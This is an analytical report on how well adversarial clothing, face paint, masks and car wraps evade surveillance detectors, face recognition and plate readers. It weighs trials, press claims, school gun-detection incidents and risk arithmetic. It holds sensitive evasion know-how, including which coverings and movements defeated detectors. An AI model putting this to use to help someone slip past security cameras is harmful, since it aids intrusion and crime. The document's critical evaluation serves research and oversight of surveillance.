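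More recent trials have concentrated on evasion. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, filmed ten people walking towards a camera with a printed patch on their foreheads. The researchers had computed the patch using black-box queries to the ArcFace model, which misidentified the wearers in 63% to 72% of frames. FaceNet, which was not used to compute the patch, misidentified them in 92% to 99%.

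A pattern seldom works better on a model it was not made for, so FaceNet was probably easier to fool in general. In digital tests, a plain grey rectangle on the forehead fooled FaceNet in 16% to 24% of comparisons and ArcFace in about 2%. A piece of another person's forehead fooled FaceNet in more than 64%. Kaznacheev and colleagues did not film people wearing either of these, so the 99% figure is weak evidence of how well the patch would transfer to a stronger model.

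In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial face recognition camera on volunteers who held a phone near their faces with a pattern on its screen. The camera failed to identify them correctly in 48% to 56% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for three older patterns displayed in the same way. They report that a blank screen or a random pattern did not cause the failure. The camera still detected a face, so the pattern affected recognition and not detection.

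Only five volunteers took part, each with five patterns per method and five attempts per pattern. All the reported rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests that the researchers counted each of the 25 patterns once rather than all 125 attempts. If so, the best method succeeded with 14 patterns and the best older method with 7. The volunteers were authorised users whom the camera failed to recognise, so at a real door they would have been refused entry. The result matters more for a watchlist, where a person benefits from not being recognised, although walking past with a phone held to the mouth might attract a guard's attention.

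The largest of these trials used face paint. For *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) took 1,120 photos of 20 people in five poses and at two distances, without paint, with a random pattern and with each of two computed patterns. They measured how often ten research models recognised that two photos showed the same person. The table gives the results for the more effective computed pattern.

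| Model | No paint | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (one of two versions) | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Mean of all ten models | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

FaceNet was again the easiest to fool, while recognition stayed above 90% for five of the ten models. The random pattern accounts for about a quarter of the average fall in recognition, so most of it came from the computed design. But the design was much less effective on real faces. TransFace, the model Borsukiewicz and colleagues had computed it against, recognised only 50% of faces when an image generator added the paint, but 91% when people wore it.

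The photos were sharp and evenly lit, which makes recognition easier. Several participants said their phones would not unlock while they wore the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that this may be because phones use stricter thresholds, and that the paint might work better against searches of very large galleries, but they tested neither idea.

### Sunglasses and ordinary masks

Ordinary face coverings are an alternative to computed patterns. Borsukiewicz and colleagues say that covering the face usually gives simpler and stronger anonymity than their paint, and 404 Media likewise suggests that the best disguise may be something the reader already owns. Whether a covering works better depends on what it hides and how good the software is.

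The largest test of masks is NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020). The researchers digitally added masks to photos of travellers entering the United States and compared them with the same people's application photos. They ran 152 algorithms on 6.2 million images, mostly with thresholds that would accept no more than 1 in 100,000 impostors.

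The best algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of genuine travellers without masks and 2.4% to 5% with masks, even though the largest masks covered about 70% of the face. Some algorithms that had failed on fewer than 1% of bare faces failed on 10% to 40% of masked ones. For the median recent algorithm, failures rose about 6-fold with a mask worn below the nose and about 30-fold with one reaching almost to the eyes.

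Software has since improved. Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a vendor's summary of NIST's continuing test, gives the best algorithm's failure rate in December 2023 as 0.60% with masks and 0.13% without. The threshold was stricter, letting through only one impostor in a million. A surgical mask is therefore a poor disguise against the best one-to-one software, at least when the wearer faces the camera in decent light. Against weaker software, it may be as effective as the face paint was. This comparison is rough because the paint and mask tests used different photos and thresholds.

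Masks can also make false matches more likely. When both the stored photo and the new one showed masks, most algorithms wrongly matched strangers 10 to 100 times more often, so an access system that enrols people in masks could make impersonation easier. When only the new photo showed a mask, most algorithms made this error slightly less often.

Sunglasses hide the eyes, which these masks left visible. In *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) digitally added dark glasses to high-quality photos, then searched for each person in a gallery that included other photos of that person. The table shows how often one of their two models ranked a stranger first.

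| Change to the photo | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Sunglasses | 0.5% | 0% |
| Blur | 0.2% | 0% |
| Sunglasses and blur | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Sunglasses and low resolution | 3.3% | 0.9% |

Sunglasses alone rarely caused an error, but they made errors much more likely when the picture was also poor, and surveillance pictures often have several faults at once. The low-resolution faces were 37 pixels square, about as detailed as the yard camera's view of a face at 4 metres. The galleries held only 575 women and 575 men, and Tian and colleagues expect more errors with larger galleries.

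A wrong top match can also harm an innocent person, because it directs investigators to a stranger as well as missing the wearer. Tian and colleagues undertook the study partly because one-to-many searches had contributed to wrongful arrests. They also point out that if the person in the probe is not in the gallery, every match is wrong.

### Software that looks for false faces

Phones, gates and online identity checks often have no guard to notice someone holding up a photo. Many therefore use presentation attack detection, which means software or sensors that check whether the camera is seeing a real, unaltered face. Some systems ask the person to blink or turn their head. Others use infrared light or measure depth, and passive software examines only the ordinary camera image.

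The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test these systems and defines two error rates:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one kind that the system accepts as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the system wrongly flags as attacks.

APCER is the share of attacks that a system accepts as genuine, and BPCER is the share of genuine users' attempts that it rejects as attacks. Changing the threshold to lower one raises the other. If a vendor quotes an APCER of 0% without the BPCER at the same threshold, the figure doesn't show that the system is usable, because a system that rejected everybody would also score 0%.

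In 2023, NIST tested 82 passive software algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks of nine kinds and 21,000 genuine images (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*). It tested all 82 on detecting impersonation and 27 of them on detecting evasion as well. NIST named the three kinds of attack that several developers could detect well and withheld the names of the other six.

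The table shows the lowest APCER any algorithm achieved when it flagged 1% of genuine images as attacks. It covers the three named kinds of attack and three of the unnamed ones.

| Kind of attack | Missed when looking for impersonation | Missed when looking for evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, edges visible | 0% | 0.9% |
| Photo or screen, edges out of view | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
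| Protective face mask | Not tested | 0% |
| Unnamed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Unnamed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Unnamed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |

These are the best results for each kind of attack, often from different algorithms, so no single product would match the whole table. Ngan and colleagues found that only a small percentage of the algorithms detected attacks notably well. Evasion was generally harder to detect than impersonation, even when the attacks were the same. The result for silicone masks is based on only 207 images. Even if those images were independent, a system with a true miss rate of 1.4% would have about a 5% chance of detecting all 207.

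Suppose an airport gate handles 10,000 genuine travellers a day. Against impersonators using type 4, the best algorithm for convenience would send 100 of those travellers to staff and miss 13% of the attackers. The best algorithm for security would miss only 1% of attackers, but it would flag 2,000 genuine travellers a day (20%), which is more than most airports could handle.

NIST's test left out infrared and depth sensors, as well as checks that require the person to move. It also used pictures of cooperative people near the centre of the frame, so the results are of little use for predicting how a system would perform with a camera filming a crowd. NIST did not name most of the attack types, so nobody outside NIST can tell whether the test included computed patterns.

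Yang and colleagues tested computed designs against four commercial services for detecting false faces. Their printed pieces passed as genuine in 41 to 48 of 50 attempts. The services were apparently better at recognising flat photos than shaped, coloured pieces that moved with a real face. This was a small test of 2023 services, but it suggests that a service that detects familiar attacks well may still miss unfamiliar ones.

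A later test by the US Department of Homeland Security covered 21 systems, 15 of them passive, on three phones. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that one passive product detected every attack and kept its BPCER within the 3% limit on two of the phones. The only other passive product to detect every attack exceeded that limit on all three. The department published the scores without names, so the first product's vendor disclosed its own result.

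### Two cases of disguise

In October 2010 a man in his twenties boarded an Air Canada flight from Hong Kong to Vancouver wearing a silicone mask of an elderly white man. He carried a boarding pass issued to an American in his fifties. The crew became suspicious when a much younger man appeared in the same seat during the flight, and Canadian border officers detained him on arrival. The mask deceived the people who checked him at boarding, and published accounts mention no face recognition software.

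In 2022 US prosecutors accused a New Jersey man of defrauding California's unemployment benefits programme using forged driving licences. The licences combined other people's details with photos of himself, some showing him in a wig. An identity-checking company's software compared these photos with his selfies and approved them because both showed the same man. A more accurate face matcher would not have stopped him, because the check failed by accepting the forged licences as genuine.

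## What happened when patterns were tried on products in use

The clothing trials described so far used research detectors that anyone can download. Evidence about complete products comes mostly from other people, including a security researcher working at home, a YouTube channel about cars and eight US Marines. Most of their tests are small and informal, but they include parts of the system that the academic trials leave out, such as the vendor's software and the rule for when a camera responds.

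### noRecognition: 31 million tests on a computer

Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional in Kansas City, spent about a year developing noRecognition, software that generates adversarial patterns for clothes and vehicles. He wanted to give people a way to opt out of automatic tracking, partly because he had felt uneasy about cameras following him at a protest. According to TechSpot, the software shows a pattern to a detection program, changes the pattern if the program still recognises the object underneath, and tries again. By August 2026 it had run about 31 million tests, and Swearingen said it had produced patterns that could defeat all 11 open-source detection models he had tried.

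*AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (Fast Company Middle East, 2026) reports that the 31.7 million tests were digital. Over a year, that averages about one test a second, far faster than anyone could print a pattern and film it. *Project noRecognition* (Paganini, 2026) calls the results promising but notes "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use".

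The number of tests is also weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds. Most of the 31 million were presumably steps in the search for a good pattern, not repeated trials of a finished one. A search that keeps the highest-scoring patterns will also keep some that scored well by chance. If one useless pattern in a million passed a digital test this way, 31 million tests would produce about 31 false passes. Retesting the chosen patterns on new pictures would identify these, but neither TechSpot nor Fast Company Middle East gives results from such retests.

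The claim about 11 models probably means that Swearingen has at least one pattern that defeats each model, rather than a single pattern that defeats all of them. He told Fast Company Middle East, "I have beat every model I have tested," and added that he was still looking for one pattern that works on many models at once.

The difference matters to anyone who has to choose one pattern to wear. Suppose that each of 11 patterns defeats the model it was designed against and two of the other ten. Together the patterns defeat all 11 models, but a person wearing one of them has only a 3 in 11 chance (27%) of going undetected by a model picked at random. The 11 results don't measure how well the pattern would work against a product built on a twelfth model.

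Some press reports then treated the open-source models as if they were the products. TechSpot wrote that the 11 models include software used in systems "associated with" three companies: Flock Safety, which makes licence plate readers, Axon, which makes police body cameras, and Clearview AI, which sells face recognition. In *An "invisible" car?*, Cluley (2026) described the models as the software behind those companies' products. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) concluded that the patterns could therefore fool the products.

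That conclusion does not follow, because a vendor can start from a public model, retrain it on its own footage, set a different confidence threshold and add other software around it. It is weakest for Clearview AI, because a pattern that hides a body from a person detector may not affect a face match. Person detection and face recognition are different problems, according to the show notes for Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, an interview with Swearingen.

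### The wrapped car and the Flock camera

Flock sells its cameras to police departments across the United States, which use them to photograph passing vehicles and check the plates against police databases in real time. The software has to detect a vehicle before it can read the plate. Swearingen's pattern was meant to prevent that detection, so it covered the car's bodywork and left the plate visible.

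On 7 August 2026, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, Swearingen and the YouTube channel Donut Media drove a wrapped 2009 Toyota Yaris past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," he told the news site TechCrunch. Cluley reported that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. Swearingen did say the wheels had been a challenge. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) noted that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

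The video made the result look less impressive. In September, Carscoops (2026) described what happened as the team covered more of the car.

| What the team covered | What the camera did |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Detected the car, with confidence above 90% |
| The bodywork | Still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect |
| The bodywork and the windows | Did not trigger |

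The early reports do not mention covered windows. Carscoops does not say whether these stages took place at Def Con, so it is unclear whether the car that the camera missed there had its windows covered. If it did, the accounts agree, but the early reports omitted the most important condition.

According to Carscoops, wrapping the bodywork was not enough because Flock's cameras also use details such as the wheels and the car's heat signature. A simplified example shows how a wrapped car could still be detected from these cues. As with the man in the yard, suppose that each part of the car adds points to a total that the detector converts to a confidence score. The detector starts from −2, and the bodywork adds 1.2 points, the windows 1, and the wheels and other cues 2.3. Swearingen says the camera saves a photo only if the confidence score for a car is at least 75%.

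| What the pattern hides | Total points | Confidence score | Result at a threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 0.92 | Photo saved |
| The bodywork | 1.3 | 0.79 | Photo saved |
| The bodywork and the windows | 0.3 | 0.57 | No photo |

With these invented numbers, wrapping only the bodywork does not prevent detection, because the windows and wheels keep the score just above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, even the fully wrapped car would be detected. The 75% figure comes from Swearingen, not Flock.

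The explanation is plausible for the wheels, because Swearingen had mentioned them himself. It is less certain for heat, because Carscoops gives no source and a camera needs a thermal sensor to measure a car's heat. Motor1's *Woman Notices Flock Cameras. Then She Does Something Drastic* discusses the infrared flash that plate cameras use, which produces a picture from reflected light rather than heat. If "heat signature" refers to this, the near-infrared picture could still have given the camera an extra cue.

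Extra cues may not be the whole explanation, because public models also learn what wheels and windows look like. Flock may have trained its software on many more pictures of cars taken from a roadside camera, and the pattern may have worked less well as a printed wrap than it did on a computer. An outsider can't separate these causes without access to the product's software.

It is equally hard to tell how much the pattern contributed to the final result. Carscoops doesn't mention the team testing a plain wrap over the bodywork and windows. Windows help make a car recognizable, so covering them could lower the score whatever is printed on the wrap. In one of the trials with people, a plain grey patch accounted for about half of the fall in detection.

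Carscoops does not give the number of passes for any stage. A single miss of the fully wrapped car would be weak evidence, because a camera that still detected the car half the time would have a 50% chance of missing it on one pass. Ten misses in ten independent passes would be much stronger evidence, showing with 95% confidence that the camera missed the car at least 74% of the time.

A fair test would also need repeated passes by ordinary cars, because plate readers make mistakes even when a car carries no pattern. According to Jalopnik, the town of Roseville, California, found that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. Although that figure is about reading plates rather than detecting cars, it shows why testers have to measure a camera's usual failure rate before they try a pattern.

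The testers could also see the camera's confidence, so they could tell that wrapping the bodywork had failed and then cover more of the car. Most drivers passing a camera on a public road would not find out whether it had taken a photo.

Neither TechSpot nor Carscoops quotes a response from Flock to the test, but the company's website, as quoted by Motor1, says that its cameras record a vehicle's make, colour and body type as well as its plate. According to Carscoops, Flock says it can also use body style, damage, roof racks and decals.

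The wrap can defeat this kind of identification only by preventing the camera from detecting the car at all. If a camera does detect the car, the distinctive pattern makes it easier to find. If the wrap prevents detection nine times out of ten, and each camera fails independently, a car that passes ten cameras has a 65% chance of being detected at least once. The police, or anyone who saw the car drive by, could then search for the only Yaris in the area with that pattern.

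Covering the windows also blocked the driver's view, and Carscoops calls the result an interesting but "wildly impractical" proof of concept. Still, a commercial camera that had detected the bare car with high confidence failed to respond to the covered one. This result is much narrower than the claim that preceded it. A year of digital tests had produced a pattern for every open model that Swearingen tried, but defeating the first product required covering more of the car than anyone could reasonably drive with.

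### Number plate overlays and the law

Other people have tried to defeat plate readers by putting overlays on the plate itself, which is usually illegal. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (Kalidasu and Ganapathy, 2026) notes that the laws vary from place to place. Some protect only people's ability to read the plate, while others also cover cameras. California's Vehicle Code bans selling or driving with a product intended to obscure a plate from people or electronic readers. UK regulations on displaying registration marks forbid any treatment of a plate that would impair a true photograph of it. Under laws like these, an overlay can be illegal even if people can still read the plate.

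An overlay also leaves the rest of the car in view, so a camera that can't read the plate may still record the make, colour, body type and decals. Motor1 makes this point about plate treatments in general.

The law on wraps is less clear. Cluley says it remains to be seen whether covering a car's bodywork with a pattern meant to fool surveillance software could become an offence. The version that worked on the Flock camera would probably be illegal anyway, because most US states limit how much a driver may darken the front side windows.

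### Clothes on sale

Swearingen also sells his patterns on clothes. He set out to raise $5,000 on Kickstarter and had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August 2026, according to the Shared Security Podcast. The range included a neck gaiter, a T-shirt and a sweatshirt, in runs of 50 each.

Fast Company Middle East reports that each garment would have a pattern generated for one person. This makes the clothes harder to evaluate than garments that share a design, because a trial of one leaves the patterns on the others untested. At best, trials of a sample could show how often designs from the same software succeed.

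Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera companies cannot train their software to resist them. This also prevents independent researchers from checking the patterns. His secrecy implies that he expects a pattern to lose its effect once vendors have seen enough of it, which can happen when someone wears it in public and cameras record it.

The Schneier on Security post *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) raises the concern that such products are mostly security theatre, which makes people feel safer without protecting them. According to the post, "Without serious testing, there is no reason to trust the technology."

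A buyer who tests a patterned shirt on a home camera can be misled, because a missing alert may have nothing to do with the shirt. Many home cameras wait for a set time after one alert before sending another, to save battery power or avoid annoying their owners. If the buyer walks past in ordinary clothes and then again in the patterned shirt, the camera may not send a second alert simply because of this delay. The buyer could rule out the delay by alternating the two outfits many times, with long enough gaps between visits.

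### Simon Weckert's shirt and the Berlin police cameras

The Berlin artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt called Digital Camouflage in response to object recognition cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station. According to 404 Media, police had recently installed the cameras, which were the first of their kind run by police in the city. The software in such cameras can flag abandoned packages and people who are lying down, loitering or fighting. Weckert objected to AI analysing people's behaviour in public, and mentioned that the cameras could pick out homeless people lying on the ground.

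Weckert's fabric was already public by late August 2026, when *Wear Your Way Out Of AI Surveilance* (List, 2026) described it as a loud pattern of saturated colours. It targets YOLO, the family of detectors used in most of the clothing trials, and he has shown it working on an open YOLO model. He has not tested it on the cameras at Kottbusser Tor because the police have not disclosed what software the cameras run.

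Reports vary in how carefully they describe which systems the shirt fools. The headline of Edwards (2026), *Artist creates camouflage shirt that's specially designed to fool AI surveillance cameras*, refers to surveillance cameras in general, but the article limits the effect to "certain" systems.

Even if the police software did include a YOLO model, the demonstration would not show that the shirt works against it, because a pattern that fools one YOLO model may fail against another. The result also depends on how the police system recognises behaviour. If it first runs a person detector and then analyses only the people it has found, a shirt that defeats the detector would also hide its wearer from the later analysis. If it looks directly for joints, such as shoulders, elbows and knees, and works out the body's position from them, the shirt might have no effect, because it doesn't change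 where the arms and legs appear. Nobody outside the police and their supplier can tell which method the system uses. The police or their supplier could test the shirt by having somebody wear it past one of the cameras.

Weckert's shirt may serve its purpose even if it does not work at Kottbusser Tor. One critic quoted on Schneier on Security says that such products are not "tried and tested", but values them as a visible sign of resistance to surveillance. That is a reason to wear the shirt to a protest, even though the cameras there may still detect the wearer.

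### Marines who needed no pattern

Eight US Marines got past a detection system without using a computed pattern. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, reports this in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). His source was Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

Engineers spent six days training a system to detect people while Marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day they put it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged the Marines to reach it from a distance undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres, two approached under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

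The somersaults are the most informative part. The two men were in plain view and wore nothing designed to fool software, but the system had learned what people look like when they walk. Tumbling puts the head, arms and legs in positions that were probably rare or absent in its training. In the AdvSerial trial, movement had a milder effect: the same clothes hid standing people much better than walking ones.

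The box and the tree are closer to ordinary hiding, because they covered much of what would reveal a person. They would hardly have fooled a guard, who would wonder why a box was crossing a traffic circle. But a person detector is built only to detect people, so the system does not respond to a moving box unless someone has added a rule for unexplained moving objects.

The Marines did not need to know how the model worked, and a burglar could copy their methods more easily than the best adversarial clothing. But the story is a second-hand account without published detection rates, and the system was a prototype with only six days of training on this task. If the eight attempts had been independent, eight successes would suggest a miss rate of at least 69%, with 95% confidence, but two of the men were under the same box. A commercial detector trained on millions of varied pictures might well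 recognise someone doing a somersault, but a test using only printed patterns and people walking normally would not show whether it did.

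## How a missed detection becomes a security failure

The exercise tested only the detector, so the Marines won as soon as it missed them. Most real sites also have locked doors, patrols or other sensors. An intruder who evades the detector must still get past these, and the damage depends on what he can do once inside.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, express this as a formula:

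risk exposure = probability of an attack × cost of its consequences

Both terms vary so much that the same pattern could be a serious threat at one site and irrelevant at another.

### What a miss costs in different uses

| Use | What a miss can cost | What else might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at an unattended site | Theft or sabotage, perhaps unnoticed until morning | Fence sensors, locks, a patrol |
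| Weapon detection in a school | Deaths within seconds | People who see the gun, checks at the door |
| Face recognition against a watchlist | A wanted person walks past | Officers who know the face, an identity check |
| Licence plate reader | A stolen car passes unrecorded | The next camera, a police patrol |
| Later search of recorded video | Lost time or a lost lead | An investigator who watches the footage |

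Unattended sites are the most exposed to adversarial patterns, because the detector may be the only thing that would prompt anyone to look. A missed license plate usually matters less, because the car may pass another camera a mile later.

The camera usually keeps recording even when the detector misses someone. Footage of the yard would still show a man in a loud jacket, which could help the police find him but would not stop him. Some systems save images only after a detection, so a miss can also mean there is no evidence. According to Swearingen, Flock's plate readers save a photo only when the confidence score is high enough, and many wireless cameras start recording only when a sensor detects movement.

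A missed detection can also hide someone from a search of recorded video. Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* cites data showing that US police have used Flock's network to look for people at least hundreds of times, with searches such as "person on skateboard". An adversarial shirt would be easy to describe in such a search, but if the software searches only the people its detector has already found, a wearer the detector missed won't be in the results. An investigator who trusts the empty list may never watch the footage.

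An adversarial pattern would add little to an attack on a school, because a pocket or backpack already hides a gun. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union says attackers usually take the weapon out very shortly before they use it (Musa, *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*). The chief executive of Omnilert, which sells gun detection software, says the software usually starts an emergency response within 20 seconds. Even a perfect detector may therefore give little warning unless the attacker carries the gun openly for a while.

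### How one attempt in ten succeeds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patterned jacket gets the man past the yard's detector in half of his attempts. Guards or other sensors catch him in 80% of the attempts that the detector misses. His chance of success is

0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1

or one attempt in ten. In ordinary clothes, he gets past the detector only 5% of the time, so he succeeds in one attempt in a hundred.

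The owner is pleased with the software and cancels the night patrol. The remaining sensors catch only 20% of the intruders that the detector misses.

| Clothes and staffing | Missed by the detector | Then caught by something else | Intruder succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes, with patrol | 5% | 80% | 1% |
| Patterned jacket, with patrol | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Ordinary clothes, no patrol | 5% | 20% | 4% |
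| Patterned jacket, no patrol | 50% | 20% | 40% |

Cancelling the patrol makes an intruder four times as likely to succeed in either outfit. In ordinary clothes, the chance of success rises from 1% to 4%, and the owner may think the savings justify the increase. In the patterned jacket, it rises from 10% to 40%, but an owner who tests the software only on people in ordinary clothes would not discover this larger increase. If five intruders in patterned jackets try separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41% with the patrol and 92% without it.

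The 80% has to come from people or sensors that don't depend on the detector. If the owner has no other sensors and replaces the patrol with an operator who checks every alert from the software but nothing else, the jacket works in half of all attempts.

Multiplying the two rates also assumes that the protections fail independently. On a foggy night, the guards might catch only 40% of the people the detector misses, and the intruder's chance would rise to 30%. A conspicuous jacket might instead help the guards catch 90% of them, and his chance would fall to 5%.

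### Two school failures without an attacker

Two incidents involving Omnilert's software in 2025 show how surveillance can fail when nobody is trying to fool it.

On 22 January, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing another student and then himself. The software raised no alarm before or during the shooting. A spokesman for the school district said the gunman was too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025).

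Omnilert gives a different explanation in a statement that WPLN News published in full. It says the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, including just one in the cafeteria, which was pointing at another part of the room. Omnilert also understands that the student kept the gun hidden until he reached the cafeteria. An injured student is suing the company, so it has a reason to blame the placement of the cameras, and the district has a reason to avoid that explanation.

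Both accounts suggest that the software never had a usable picture of the gun. The same cafeteria camera later triggered an alert when police drew their weapons, so the software was evidently running, but one alert is little evidence of how reliably it detects guns.

If Omnilert is right, a better detector would hardly have helped. Suppose a gun is equally likely to appear in front of any of a school's cameras, and the software finds 95% of the guns that appear on the cameras it monitors. If it monitors a quarter of the cameras, it will find about 24% of guns. A perfect detector would raise that to 25%, while doubling the number of monitored cameras with the existing software would raise it to about 48%.

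The school also had two police officers, visitor checkpoints and shatter-resistant film on the windows, according to Tennessee Firefly. The checkpoints and film were of little use against a student who was already entitled to be inside.

The second incident was a false alarm. On 20 October, the software flagged a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, as possibly having a gun, but he had been eating crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the following timeline.

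| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software sends an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Three safety officials review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

The student told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, and found only the empty bag. The people checking the alert had cancelled it within two minutes, but the principal did not know. According to The Banner, a state inspector general found that users who zoomed in on the image on a phone could miss the cancellation message.

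The inspector general also concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, not to the bag. A company spokesperson instead blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. In either case, the detector's mistake became dangerous only because staff acted on an alert that their colleagues had already cancelled.

The district's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Some of the others may have been correct detections, such as an officer's gun. But reviewers who cancel nearly every alert may come to expect that the next one can be canceled too, and so dismiss a real threat.

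### Plate readers and the wrong car

Flock's plate readers contributed to a similar failure. Schneier quotes a writer whom police stopped in a Range Rover on loan from the manufacturer. The police were looking for the plate 34 03 DTM, but somebody had entered it in Flock's system as 34 DTM. The writer's plate was 34 10 DTM, and the cameras did not read the small middle digits, so the system reported a match.

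Flock replied that the software had worked as instructed. The software reports partial matches because police often have only part of a plate number, and officers are supposed to compare the full plates before they act. According to the writer, police were tracking four other cars with similar plates around Minnesota that week. The incomplete entry could have triggered alerts anywhere in the country where police used Flock.

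Plate-reading accuracy would not predict this failure, because the incomplete entry and the matching rule would have produced the alert even if the camera had read every character. Jalopnik reported 29% accuracy for Roseville, California, but that figure is second-hand and covers one town. It does not show how often plate readers elsewhere make mistakes, or how often a misread plate leads to a wrongful stop.

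Even when a system's error rate is very low, most of its alerts can be false if wanted cars are rare. Suppose 100,000 cars pass a network of cameras and 10 of them are stolen. The system correctly flags 9 of the stolen cars and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, which adds 10 false alerts. More than half of its 19 alerts are therefore false.

### Do real attackers use adversarial patterns?

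Ordinary errors may greatly outnumber successful attacks because few intruders wear patterns. In the yard example, the detector misses 5% of people in ordinary clothes and 50% of people in patterned jackets. If one intruder in a hundred wears a patterned jacket, the detector misses about ten intruders in ordinary clothes for every one in a patterned jacket. The numbers of misses would be equal if one intruder in eleven wore a patterned jacket.

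*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known argument that such attacks are rare. Many adversarial attacks use patterns designed with gradients, which show how each small change to an input would change a model's output. The paper argues that real attackers defeat machine learning systems with much simpler tactics.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from an adversarial example. They also obtained data from a cybersecurity company whose software detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the software could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the others, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

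Their explanation is that attackers choose the cheapest method that achieves their goal. Researchers rarely measure what attacks cost. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's time and skill.

Raff and colleagues also think that most organisations face little risk. They cite experiments in which attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time when the attacker had imperfect knowledge of the model, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. They also discuss a printed patch worn on a hat to defeat face recognition. People can see from an obvious sticker that the wearer is trying to hide, so it may attract more scrutiny than a bare face would.

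They then ask when it is worth hardening a model against attacks, given that hardened models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. If every error costs the same, hardening is worthwhile only if

*z* < *A* × *p*

where *z* is the loss of accuracy, *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy and *p* is the share of its predictions that are attacks. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of predictions, the owner should accept a loss of no more than 0.95 percentage points. This ignores the cost of training and assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds.

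For surveillance, the assumption that all errors are equally harmful is doubtful. Suppose that only one prediction in 100,000 is an attack, but a successful attack does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error. The acceptable loss of accuracy is then 0.94 points, almost the same as before. Rare attacks can therefore justify giving up some accuracy for protection at a power station, but probably not at a car park.

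The evidence that attackers don't use these methods is also weaker than the title suggests. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove the claim, and their case studies concern phishing and spam, not cameras. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks, but cites Apruzzese and colleagues instead of reporting a new search.

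Incident databases also record false alarms much more reliably than successful evasions. The AI Incident Database lists another false Omnilert alert, which led staff at Parkville High School to move students. A burglar who evades a detector sets off no alert. If the owner later finds him on the footage, she may blame the miss on poor light and never report an attack.

Attackers can also use a pattern without computing gradients themselves. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep whichever works best. A burglar who can buy a shirt with the pattern already printed on it needs even less skill.

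The argument that criminals don't need adversarial patterns because they already have hoods, masks and stolen plates is strongest where the system has to identify someone. A mask may defeat weaker face recognition, and a stolen plate makes a plate reader record the wrong identity. But neither stops a detector from finding a person in a fenced yard. A burglar there could instead hide behind something, move in an unusual way or leave before the guards arrive. If one of these simpler methods works, the burglar doesn't need an adversarial pattern.

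### Why the risk may be growing

Patterns are becoming cheaper. Swearingen produced his with software that one person developed in about a year. In *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don’t expect an invisibility cloak*, Vargas (2026) reports that such clothing is becoming affordable enough for ordinary wardrobes, though the patterns confuse only certain systems. If someone sells a pattern that works reliably on a common product, buying it could be the cheapest way to attack some sites.

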